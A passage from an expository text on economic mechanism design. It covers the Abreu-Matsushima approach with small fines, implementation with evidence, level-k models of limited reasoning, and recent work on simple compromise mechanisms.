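Making the pieces smaller also makes the list longer. If three agents slip independently with probability p, the chance that nobody has slipped by the end of the list is about exp(−3Kp). A piece is worth 0.99/K to agents 2 and 3, so the fine still deters them in the last place if

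Kξ exp(−3Kp) > 0.99.

The left side is largest when K is 1/(3p). With ξ at 0.002, the condition requires p to be below about 1 in 4,000. Above that rate, the fine cannot be effective in every place, however long the list is. A smaller ε lowers this limit because the planner has to reduce the fine. Letting people enter one answer and have it copied automatically would help if they could still change individual places.

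*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) deals with the related problem that people may be unable to pay large fines. It assumes that agents can support their claims with evidence, such as documents, and that the evidence they have depends on the state. Its main mechanism uses fines large enough to outweigh any difference between outcomes. A second mechanism adapts Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 approach to make the fines arbitrarily small, but it needs lotteries and at least three agents. It can implement any rule that prescribes different outcomes only where the available evidence differs.

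### People who reason only a few steps

The two-round mechanism that Arya and colleagues designed for participants who know different things avoids the long list of reports. Its set of messages is small and stays the same size however closely the planner wants to approximate her rule. But some collective decisions will not meet its separability conditions.

Another approach is to model limited reasoning directly. In a level-k model, a level-0 agent follows some fixed habit, a level-1 agent gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 agent to level 1, and so on. The prediction for the 1992 mechanism depends heavily on the level-0 habit. In state θ of the Borda example, with agent 1 honest, if level-0 agents tell the truth, then agents 2 and 3 tell the truth at every level, because a lone lie does not change the outcome and leads to a fine.

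If level-0 agents instead choose between θ and θ′ at random in each place, a level-1 agent is honest in the first two places and lies in the other 999. Each further level adds one honest place, so an agent must reach level 1,000 to be honest throughout. Subjects in the two-colour experiments managed about four steps of reasoning. A planner therefore gains far more by making honesty the natural starting point than by teaching people to reason a few steps further.

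de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, ask which rules a planner can implement if she designs the mechanism for such people from the start. They find that the set is surprisingly similar to the one for fully rational agents in equilibrium. A rule that works for every possible level-0 habit must satisfy a slightly weakened form of strict incentive compatibility. The same condition is sufficient for several particular habits, including truth-telling and random choice. Shallow reasoning is therefore not a fundamental barrier to implementation, though it can defeat a mechanism that needs a thousand steps.

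de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2023), in *Continuous level-k mechanism design*, add that level-k implementation survives small errors in the planner's model "essentially for free", while the corresponding requirement is very demanding for equilibrium. The result depends on agents who really do reason in levels.

Other recent work gives up generality to get a mechanism that people might use. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) gives a simple sequential mechanism for one particular rule, which selects a compromise between the parties. It cites Jackson's critique in arguing that a tractable and realistic mechanism is valuable in itself, even when general theorems already show that the rule is implementable. Designing for one rule lets a planner use that rule's special features, which Abreu and Matsushima's construction can't do because it has to work for almost every rule.
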